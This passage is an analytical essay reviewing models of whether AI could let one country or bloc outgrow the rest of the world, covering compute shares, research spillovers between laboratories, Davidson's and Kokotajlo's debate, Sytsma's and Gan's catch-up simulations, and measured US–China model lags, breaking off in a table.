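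Economists don't know how much a real shortage of compute would slow a follower. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the pace of research rises in proportion to compute, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would do research seven times more slowly. If the pace rises with the square root of compute, that country would be about 2.7 times slower.

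### When several laboratories improve each other

So far we have assumed that each country's AI research builds only on its own earlier research. In practice, laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's software. Burtsev models how this sharing affects the condition for AI research to speed itself up.

He starts with one laboratory and calculates how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for research getting harder. This number works like the reproduction number of a disease: improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if it is above one and die away if it is below one. To calculate it, he multiplies the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring by the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder.

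The number can rise above one, then fall again as research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios it starts at 0.75, climbs slightly above one and drops back well before AGI. That short period above one still helps bring AGI forward from 24 years away to about 13. Burtsev chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, not to forecast dates.

A field can be self-amplifying even when no single laboratory in it is, because improvements can spread between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each make one unit of improvement, and each unit leads to 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other. On its own, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains fade. Together, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, and the gains of both keep growing.

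Burtsev compares three such networks. In the first, a closed network, laboratories share little, and the leader's own number starts at exactly one. In the second, an open network, every laboratory's number is below one, but improvements spread easily. The third has competing blocs that put in more effort and pass on improvements slowly. The blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open network and 10.4 for the closed one. The open network is then the fastest from AGI to superintelligence, taking 2.8 years, compared with about 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed network, even though it puts in the least effort.

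The effect of secrecy on a leading country depends on that country's own number. If it is above one, the country can stop sharing and continue to accelerate while the others lose its help. If it is below one and the field as a whole is above one, cutting research links with other countries ends the leader's acceleration, which depended partly on work done abroad. The leader might still end up ahead of its rivals, but its own research would be slower than if it had kept sharing.

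Nobody has measured how much laboratories improve each other. Anthropic evidently thinks the effect is real, because it said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

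## The argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could lead in AI research for years without its economy growing much faster than others. In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether AI could also make a whole economy grow faster, and whether the leading country might then come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and says he holds its conclusions tentatively.

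### Output that buys workers

Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but not to produce more adult workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less output than the last, because there are too few workers to run it. In a typical rich economy, doubling the machines alone raises output by roughly a third. Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then build workers as it builds factories, and doubling both workers and machines would at least double output.

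That would make growth fast, but growth accelerates only if a bigger economy also improves its technology more quickly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls this increasing returns to scale. A bigger economy makes more discoveries, and every worker and machine can use each of them, so doubling the workers and machines more than doubles output.

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, and the bottlenecks that could slow AI research might also hold back the whole economy. Davidson's own earlier Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

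If growth accelerates, a lead in output widens in the same way as a lead in AI capability. Suppose two countries don't trade and follow the same accelerating growth path, and the leader's economy starts out 50 per cent larger. At 3 per cent growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times the size of the follower's.

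### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade can draw on their partners' workers, machines and ideas, so Davidson treats a trading bloc, rather than a country, as the unit that grows. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. It would also struggle to bargain for a larger share, because the others would know that without a deal it would shrink relative to them. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

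By Davidson's method, though, a bloc with a bare majority of 51 per cent of output is only about 16 months ahead of the rest at 3 per cent growth. It would reach 99 per cent only if its economy doubled every ten or eleven weeks. A bloc that started with 70 per cent would get there if its economy doubled about every four years. Davidson thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but he expects machines and buildings to double only about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that pace, the bloc that started with 51 per cent would end up with about 72 per cent.

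To show that one country could produce more than half of world output, Davidson points to Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. He multiplies the present ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, 1 to 3, by the same factor of eight. That gives 8 to 3, or a US share of a little over 70 per cent. The same calculation for China, which starts from about 20 per cent, gives two-thirds.

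The comparison starts more than 250 years too early, and a later starting date gives a much smaller multiple. *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, by the economist Angus Maddison, puts Britain's share of world GDP at 2.9 per cent in 1700 and 9.1 per cent in 1870. The share had already reached 5.2 per cent by 1820, when steam had barely begun to affect productivity.

The US starting share also depends on how one measures output. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, or $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries. US output of about $32.6 trillion is 26 per cent of the first total and 15 per cent of the second. Purchasing power parity is probably the better measure for a country that plans to rely on its own production.

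| British period used | Growth relative to the rest of the world | US share, starting from 25% | US share, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 (Davidson) | 8 times | 73% | 59% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.4 times | 53% | 37% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 38% | 24% |

Britain is also a poor example of a leader outgrowing the rest of the world, because even with its empire it produced only about a quarter of world output in 1870. By 1913 Britain's share without the empire had fallen to 8.3 per cent. The United States, which had started by copying British mills, had increased its share from 1.8 per cent in 1820 to 19.1 per cent. Immigration and land explain much of the American rise, and Maddison's early figures are rough. But if the industrial revolution is the model, that history favours large followers at least as much as the leader.

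An alliance could pass half of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5 per cent. That majority disappears at purchasing power parity, where the smaller US share alone would cut the total to about 40 per cent.

### Doing without other countries' goods

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an American firm would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. He imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. A leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would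 soon make up the loss. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

This reply works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the other countries have 40 per cent. If the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level and the others' output falls only to half, each side is left with 20 per cent of the original total, and the leader has lost its majority.

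Nobody knows how the losses from separation would be divided, but each side now controls things the other needs. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with a group of rich democracies built around the G7. It found that the democracies dominated semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, while China dominated critical raw materials and connected devices, and led in energy. The two sides were level in AI models. China's hold on the supply of magnets and batteries is especially important because, as Rhodium Group points out, manufacturers need both for industrial and humanoid robots. An American-led bloc that cut off China would be short of parts for the robots that were supposed to make its losses temporary.

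### Copying, and the effort to stop it

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, included a graph of how performance improved as the model used more compute to answer. Davidson thinks even this graph made similar models much easier to build. He also thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting hold of a new chip or robot and taking it apart.

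To prevent copying, a government would have to forbid many sales that its own companies wanted to make, as in Choi and Shim's simulated ban. It could in principle allow sales priced high enough to make up for the foreign competition they create, but Davidson thinks this would take a lot of coordination. Blocking sales would also make the leading country poorer at first, and many Americans would object to making the whole world poorer to dominate other democracies.

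He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether either would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports and outgrow authoritarian countries together. A bloc led by China might do the same. Or a small group might seize power in the United States, use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that helped others catch up.

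A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world by trading only within itself could later split in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises. He gives more weight to two other answers, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

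The answer about government power works for a single country but not for an alliance, which Davidson considers the most likely case. By his figures, the United States already produces almost exactly half the output of the American-led bloc. If it gained more from AI than its allies did, it would soon be large enough to outgrow them too. The allies would have to trust it not to do so, and might well keep trading with China as insurance.

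### Would leaks stop once AI did the research?

Kokotajlo disagreed in a comment on Davidson's post and pointed to the section on leaks and spies in his own 2019 article. He argued that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, a rival's engineers would still take months or years to copy a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished.

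He also expected fewer leaks. Once AI systems do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and nobody can place a human spy among the researchers. It should be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop an industry full of people. A country with much better AI would also be harder to hack. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

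His example was Israel with a six-month lead. While writing, he abandoned the version in which Israel had 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. A small country could therefore win only if it also had a large share of the chips, or if its rivals could not use theirs well.

Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, he argued, it should make copying at least 100 times faster, because someone who copies starts with a product to study. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be nearly true if followers had equally good AI, but he expected them to be too far behind.

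Davidson partly conceded that point. He considered the scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast Kokotajlo helped to write, in which AI research accelerates extremely fast. He guessed that a six-month lead in that scenario might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. German firms using Chinese AI might then be too slow at copying American products. But he expected rapid software progress to end eventually, and followers to then get AI about as good as the leader's.

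Davidson's main answer is that even if one country had nearly all the best AI, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. American AI companies could make the most money by selling their systems' advice abroad, for instance by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Whoever kept the profit, the German government could tax the output, and the first robots would build more robots in Germany.

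A company with a monopoly, such as ASML, could also refuse a bad offer, wait a few months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around such a company by hacking it, buying it or hiring its suppliers. He also pointed out that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways on African, American and Indian soil and still dominated those places. Davidson called the comparison chilling but still thought the United States as a whole would pull ahead only if its government restricted trade.

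The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly the leader could build its own factories. In an appendix, Davidson considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. If its capital doubled once a year, as he expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. After debating with Kokotajlo, he thought such a takeover more plausible than before, because the company's AI would keep improving after AGI and could design faster-growing industry. He would still bet against it. Much the same calculation would apply to a small country.

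Kokotajlo himself provided some of the best evidence against his position in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), where he wrote that his 2019 argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The lead in time doesn't grow even if every project keeps its ideas secret. If the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, its lead in months shrinks sharply, because everyone else is speeding up by using the same research. Secrecy protects a lead only if the leader does a large part of the world's research. Kokotajlo guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 per cent of the important work at the start of an acceleration lasting several years.

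Kokotajlo's case about spies is still fairly strong. Even good spies don't remove a lead at once. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, and Kokotajlo notes that it still needed four more years to build its own. But the leader would not remove people from research until late. Kokotajlo told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major AI laboratories think China has probably penetrated them already. If so, before the leaks stop, a rival could steal the systems that start the acceleration. And fewer spies would not help a leader that sold its products abroad, as Kokotajlo expects it to.

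### Research is a small part of growth

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses US figures to dispute a common expectation that AI will transform the economy mainly through research. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Public research is much smaller but spreads its benefits more widely, and a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens suggests that it contributed about another 0.2 points. Together they account for about a fifth of the growth.

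About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's long-run share of growth in output per hour, because new technology is one reason firms buy more equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent. In a standard growth model with that figure, 0.4 percentage points of growth from research would eventually lead to enough investment to add almost 0.3 more. Research would then account for still only about a third of the growth in output per hour.

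Epoch AI also argues that researchers will be hard to replace. It listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, running equipment and directing studies. By the time AI can do all 14 tasks, it will probably be able to do most other jobs too. Those jobs matter more to the economy, since the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

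None of this refutes Davidson's argument, because his feedback loop involves all labour, not only research. Epoch AI agrees that automating work across the economy could accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Producers in a larger economy would learn from making more things, even without more laboratories.

The catch-up objection is much stronger against the idea that a country could outgrow the world because it had the best automated researchers. The country would also need robots, power stations and factories, and businesses everywhere would have to change how they worked. These changes would take longer than improving software, so followers would have more time to catch up. They would also expose the technology to millions of people who could copy it. China's strength in devices and raw materials would matter more, and a small country's lead in software would matter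 less.

### Claiming the solar system

Even if one country outgrew the rest, its dominance might not last. Davidson accepts that technology must eventually reach a limit. The leader would then stop growing, and the other countries would catch up.

He suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. These might include the high seas, but by far the largest are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that could use all of it might produce up to a billion times as much, if it had enough raw materials.

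Suppose the United States reached 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy. When other countries caught up in technology, they would have equally good machines but only the remaining tenth of the energy to run them. The United States could gain this advantage by claiming energy in proportion to its share of the world economy, as long as it did so when that share was at its highest.

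It is less clear whether a country could take more than its share, and Davidson doesn't try to settle the question. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, particularly if the others saw that they would be powerless without the rest. But the first country to reach the resources might be able to take nearly all of them.

The leading country would have only as long as its lead lasts to build an industry in space before anyone else could. A lead of 14 years might be enough, but six months probably would not be, unless the country's factories were already doubling within weeks.

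The leading country would also have to defend what it claimed in space, and Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his argument. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Countries facing permanent exclusion from space would have strong reason to threaten the leader while its people and launch sites were still on Earth.

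## Simulations of a leader and a follower

Davidson's argument depends on a leading economy growing faster than others can copy it, but he does not model how strong the feedback and the copying would have to be. Two models published in 2026 do. Sytsma simulates the income gap between two blocs of countries over twenty years, and Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how many months a follower needs to catch a leader that stops. Their results look very different, largely because they assume very different copying speeds.

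### Three connected gaps

In Sytsma's model, each bloc produces goods with capital, human workers and AI systems that can fully replace those workers. He tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their methods are, including their AI. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI their businesses use. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power supply that run the AI.

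He measures every gap as a natural logarithm. A log gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, a log gap of 1 means 2.7 times as much, and a log gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much. Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in technology gap = φ + λ₁ × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

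change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λ₃ × hardware gap

The leader may want to use more AI than its chips can run. If its lead in deployment is larger than its lead in hardware, the shortfall is the difference between the two, and the leader can use only the part of its deployment lead that its hardware supports.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
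| λ₁ | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

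If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is the sum of the technology gap and the usable deployment gap. If investment adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but when hardware is plentiful, this delay cannot make a growing gap shrink.

Sytsma based some of the ranges on data. The range for deployment comes from smartphone adoption, which rose from 10 to 50 per cent in four years, and the range for hardware comes from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP a year. He found no evidence on β and ρ, so he let them vary from no effect to a dominant one.

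### Three ways for a lead to feed itself

The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, a lead grows only if the gaps reinforce each other faster than they shrink. Sytsma calls such a growing lead a decisive economic advantage, to distinguish it from a first-mover advantage that wears off.

The simplest route is a positive λ₁, which makes a technology gap widen by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. Even a small positive value is a strong assumption, because λ₁ acts on the logarithm of the gap. If the leader's technology starts out 10 per cent better than the follower's and nothing else affects the gap, then after twenty years it is twice as good when λ₁ is 0.1 and more than a million times as good when λ₁ is 0.25.

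This route requires something close to the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. For two countries on the same growth path, with a small gap between them and no copying, λ₁ equals the growth rate times (total elasticity − 1). Copying lowers λ₁, so a country with accelerating AI research may still not pull away if others copy fast enough.

A second route runs through deployment. Businesses that use AI produce data and experience that improve it, and better AI persuades more businesses to use it. With plenty of hardware, a lead shrinks only if two conditions hold:

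λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ

The first condition means that the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to shrink by themselves. The second means that this tendency is stronger than the loop between them. If both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, the product on the left is 0.04, and the loop is stronger once β and ρ are both above 0.2. A leader could then pull away even though either gap alone would close.

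The third route applies when hardware is scarce. The leader spends part of its higher income on chips and power, runs more AI, learns from using it and earns still more. With fast investment, the lead grows if β × μ is greater than λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ). For example, if λ₁ is −0.15, λ₃ is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.45. If the leader reinvests twice as heavily, so that μ is 0.1, β only has to exceed 0.15. A chip shortage protects the leader in this case because the leader can better afford the chips, even though the shortage limits how much AI it can use.

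### Half of the runs reach a hundredfold gap

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing random values from the ranges in the table. He also varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About a fifth of the runs converged under every setting. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20, which requires the leader to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout.

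| Head start | Investment | Gap shrinks | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps grew, so in the model the size of the initial lead mostly affects how soon the gap becomes extreme.

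A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. λ₁ was positive in 1,942 of them, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80, and the loop between deployment and learning drove it in only two. The loop is rarely the final cause because a leader that uses much more AI soon runs short of chips, after which reinvestment drives the gap. In a shorter essay, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

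He then tested whether the follower could stop the gap from growing once the leader was five times as rich. In the most effective policy, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. The strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in 92.8 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5 per cent of the runs with it. A milder policy, which limits the leader's sales and influence in other countries, prevented such a gap in 19.3 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology and 0.8 per cent of the runs with it.

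Acting earlier helped the follower. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower started while the income gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that a follower that waits for proof that the gap is growing may act too late.

### The result depends on the ranges

These shares depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assume that advances in technology speed up further advances. All of those runs must diverge, because λ₂ is always negative, and the second condition for a shrinking gap fails when λ₁ is positive. At most three-eighths of the runs could have converged.

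About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those (78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. So did 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 per cent). For a rough correction, readers can weight these two rates by their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcement is.

| Chance that technology feeds itself | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
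| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's draws) | 51% |

Even these figures assume that self-reinforcement, if it happens, is as likely to be strong as weak. Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would affect the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and two draws in five would be positive instead of five in eight.

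The conversion is also doubtful. Sytsma calculates a difference in growth rates, which adds the same amount to the log gap every year, but in the model he uses it as λ₁, which multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that ratio, his version widens the gap more slowly than the original estimate implies, and above it the gap widens faster and faster.

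The equations also keep the same coefficients for twenty years. According to a footnote in the RAND study, if catch-up grew stronger with distance, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. Suppose, for example, that λ₁ starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.05 each time the log gap grows by 1. It reaches zero at a log gap of 4, so if nothing else affects the technology gap, that gap settles at about 55-fold. The equations also leave out any physical limit to technology, which would eventually close even that gap.

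The policy results depend just as heavily on one assumed number. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so it can make λ₁ negative only in runs where λ₁ started below 0.06, which is 12 per cent of the positive range. The policy prevented 11.5 per cent of the hundredfold gaps, about what this share would suggest. A stronger policy would have prevented more, and Sytsma does not ask whether a country a fifth as rich as its rival could carry out even this one. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

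Sytsma also counts decisive economic advantages more broadly than the definition allows. A leader has such an advantage when the follower's feasible policies can no longer restore the balance, but in the simulations he counts any run in which the equations make a gap grow. That includes the runs that never reached a hundredfold gap, in which the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after twenty years. It also includes the hardware-driven runs, in which a follower that was five times poorer could usually still prevent a hundredfold gap. Preventing a hundredfold gap is a weak test, though, because a 90-fold gap counts as success.

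Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts and that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. He leaves out trade, so he can't use the model to test Davidson's point that American companies might profit most by selling their AI's help to factories abroad. He also leaves out other countries, alliances and the possibility of losing control of the AI. When he relaxes the assumption that AI can fully replace workers, he finds that gaps can still grow without limit, although the timing changes.

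The model is most useful for showing that a country's lead could grow even without self-reinforcing research, if the country reinvested its income in hardware. But this happened in only 2 per cent of all runs, and it still requires using AI to improve AI at a rate nobody has measured.

### Catching a leader that stops

Gan asks a narrower question about the shorter period between two milestones: an AI that automates the engineering side of AI research, and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, a capability index runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and its progress accelerates so much that the second half takes only three months.

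The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × capability gap

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI. Copying the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month, as in Nelson and Phelps's preferred model, and stops if the follower overtakes.

A simplified example shows why a follower six months behind might need twelve months to catch up once the leader stops. One unit is the distance the leader covers in a month. Before the leader stops, the follower is six units behind and also advances one unit a month, with 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research, so it copies 13.3 per cent of the gap each month.

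| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

After the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at its original speed. It slows down because there is less to copy as the gap closes, and by the end it depends almost entirely on its own slow research. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ. Here *u* is 4, and ln(5)/0.133 is about 12.

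However, Gan chose the model's parameters to produce the twelve-month catch-up time. Both that figure and the lag come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that a group of forecasters wrote in about a week. They judged that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months. They also judged that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

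Gan calculated how much copying these two judgements imply. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower copies 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and copying provides 81 per cent of its progress at the start. In the simplified version, this share varies widely with the size of the lead. With a catch-up time of 12 months, copying provides 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. The 18 months between the milestones is also an illustrative figure from the forecasters, and Gan assumed how fast compute grows and how much it speeds up research.

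### More compute, less time

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much faster. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would reach the leader's current level in 4.4 months without copying anything. In his model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the same AI can do research twice as fast after a year. The leader made its last six months of progress with less compute than it has now. With today's compute, the same work would take about 5.1 months, and the follower's compute keeps growing, which shortens the time to 4.4 months.

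With half the leader's compute, the follower would have as much as the leader had six months earlier. It would repeat the leader's progress at the same pace, so it would need six months to reach the leader's current level.

The twelve months may be too long. Gan's main scenario implies that the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under Gan's square-root rule, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute that was six months behind would catch up in about ten months without copying, and sooner if it copied. However, China may use its compute less productively, or the square-root rule may overstate the follower's research speed.

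A leader could delay the follower's catch-up, but none of the measures simulated would make the gap permanent. Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security at the leader's laboratories, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity, as a long-term restriction on chips might do, raises it to 13.3 months.

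If both countries paused, the capability gap would stay the same while compute kept growing. A follower that secretly restarted after one year would need 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and one that restarted after two years would need 5.7 months. Gan uses these catch-up times in a game-theoretic model of pause agreements, in which the monitoring needed to deter cheating eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

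A follower that relies on copying would struggle to stay ahead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it. The follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same capability level and date. The leader still reaches the second milestone first after it restarts.

### The lag shrinks while the gap grows

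Gan's equations also cover the case in which both countries run at full speed without stopping, with the follower starting six months and about 0.06 index points behind. The leader reaches the second milestone after 18 months. The follower is then only about a third of the way there, so the capability gap has grown more than tenfold. But the follower's time lag has fallen to about five months, because the leader covered most of the distance in its last few months.

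If the leader progresses at a steady pace, the gap settles at a fixed level, as in the older models. Measured in months of the leader's progress, that gap is always less than 1/δ. If the follower copies at 10.6 per cent a month (δ = 0.106), it settles no more than about nine and a half months behind, however fast the leader progresses.

Nothing in Gan's model would make the leader's five-month lead permanent, unless the leader used it to attack or disarm the follower. This result follows partly from Gan's assumptions that copying never gets harder and that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's.

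### How fast does copying work?

When λ₁ is negative in Sytsma's model, a technology gap shrinks by a fixed share per year, much as it does under Gan's rule, but Gan's rule closes the gap much faster. Sytsma's fastest rate is 0.30 a year, which by itself halves a gap in about 2.3 years. Gan's rate is equivalent to about 1.28 a year, which halves a gap in six and a half months.

Gan models a gap in the ability of the best AI models, and a laboratory can distil a rival's model soon after its release. Sytsma models a gap in technology across a whole economy, where businesses need years to change how they work, so it is reasonable to expect slower copying. He based his range of catch-up speeds on studies of how quickly research loses its value to the firm that paid for it. But he also used the progress of AI software to set the upper limit for λ₁, so in his simulations the leader can improve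 at the speed of software while the follower catches up at the speed of ordinary industry.

The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose two countries grow according to the same law, with a total elasticity of 1.2. A small lead widens if 0.2 times the growth rate of AI capability exceeds the rate of copying. At Sytsma's fastest rate of copying, the lead starts to widen once capability doubles every five and a half months, which is only slightly faster than his estimate for recent AI software. At Gan's rate, capability would have to double in less than six weeks.

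The models also differ in how strongly copying responds to very large gaps. In Sytsma's equations, copying strengthens with the logarithm of the gap, so its effect falls between those in the two older models of imitation. With the same coefficient *c*, a hundredfold gap adds 99*c* to the follower's growth in Nelson and Phelps's model, 4.6*c* in Sytsma's and slightly less than *c* in the logistic model. Historical data were not enough to determine which model is right for countries, and nobody has observed a hundredfold gap between AI developers.

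In both new models, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower, whereas in Burtsev's it flows both ways. His model also includes the time needed to build and deploy an improved AI, which limits how fast a lead can compound. With a six-month development cycle, each improvement would have to lead to one at least 1.28 times as large in the next cycle for a gap to widen at Sytsma's maximum rate of 0.5 a year. Copying by the follower would raise that requirement.

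## How far followers trail the leading AI developers

Sytsma and Gan disagree so widely partly because nobody has directly measured how fast a follower copies a leader. Several organisations have measured a related gap, the time between the release of a leading AI model and the release of a follower's model that does equally well on tests. In mid-2026 most of them put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind the best American ones.

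Researchers compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. The two comparisons largely overlap because the leading American developers keep their best models closed and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

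### From fourteen months to about four

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Its scores for individual models show how the lag has changed. Each model below had the highest score of any Chinese model when it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | Months since an American model first scored at least as high | Points below the best American model |
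|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 | 3 |
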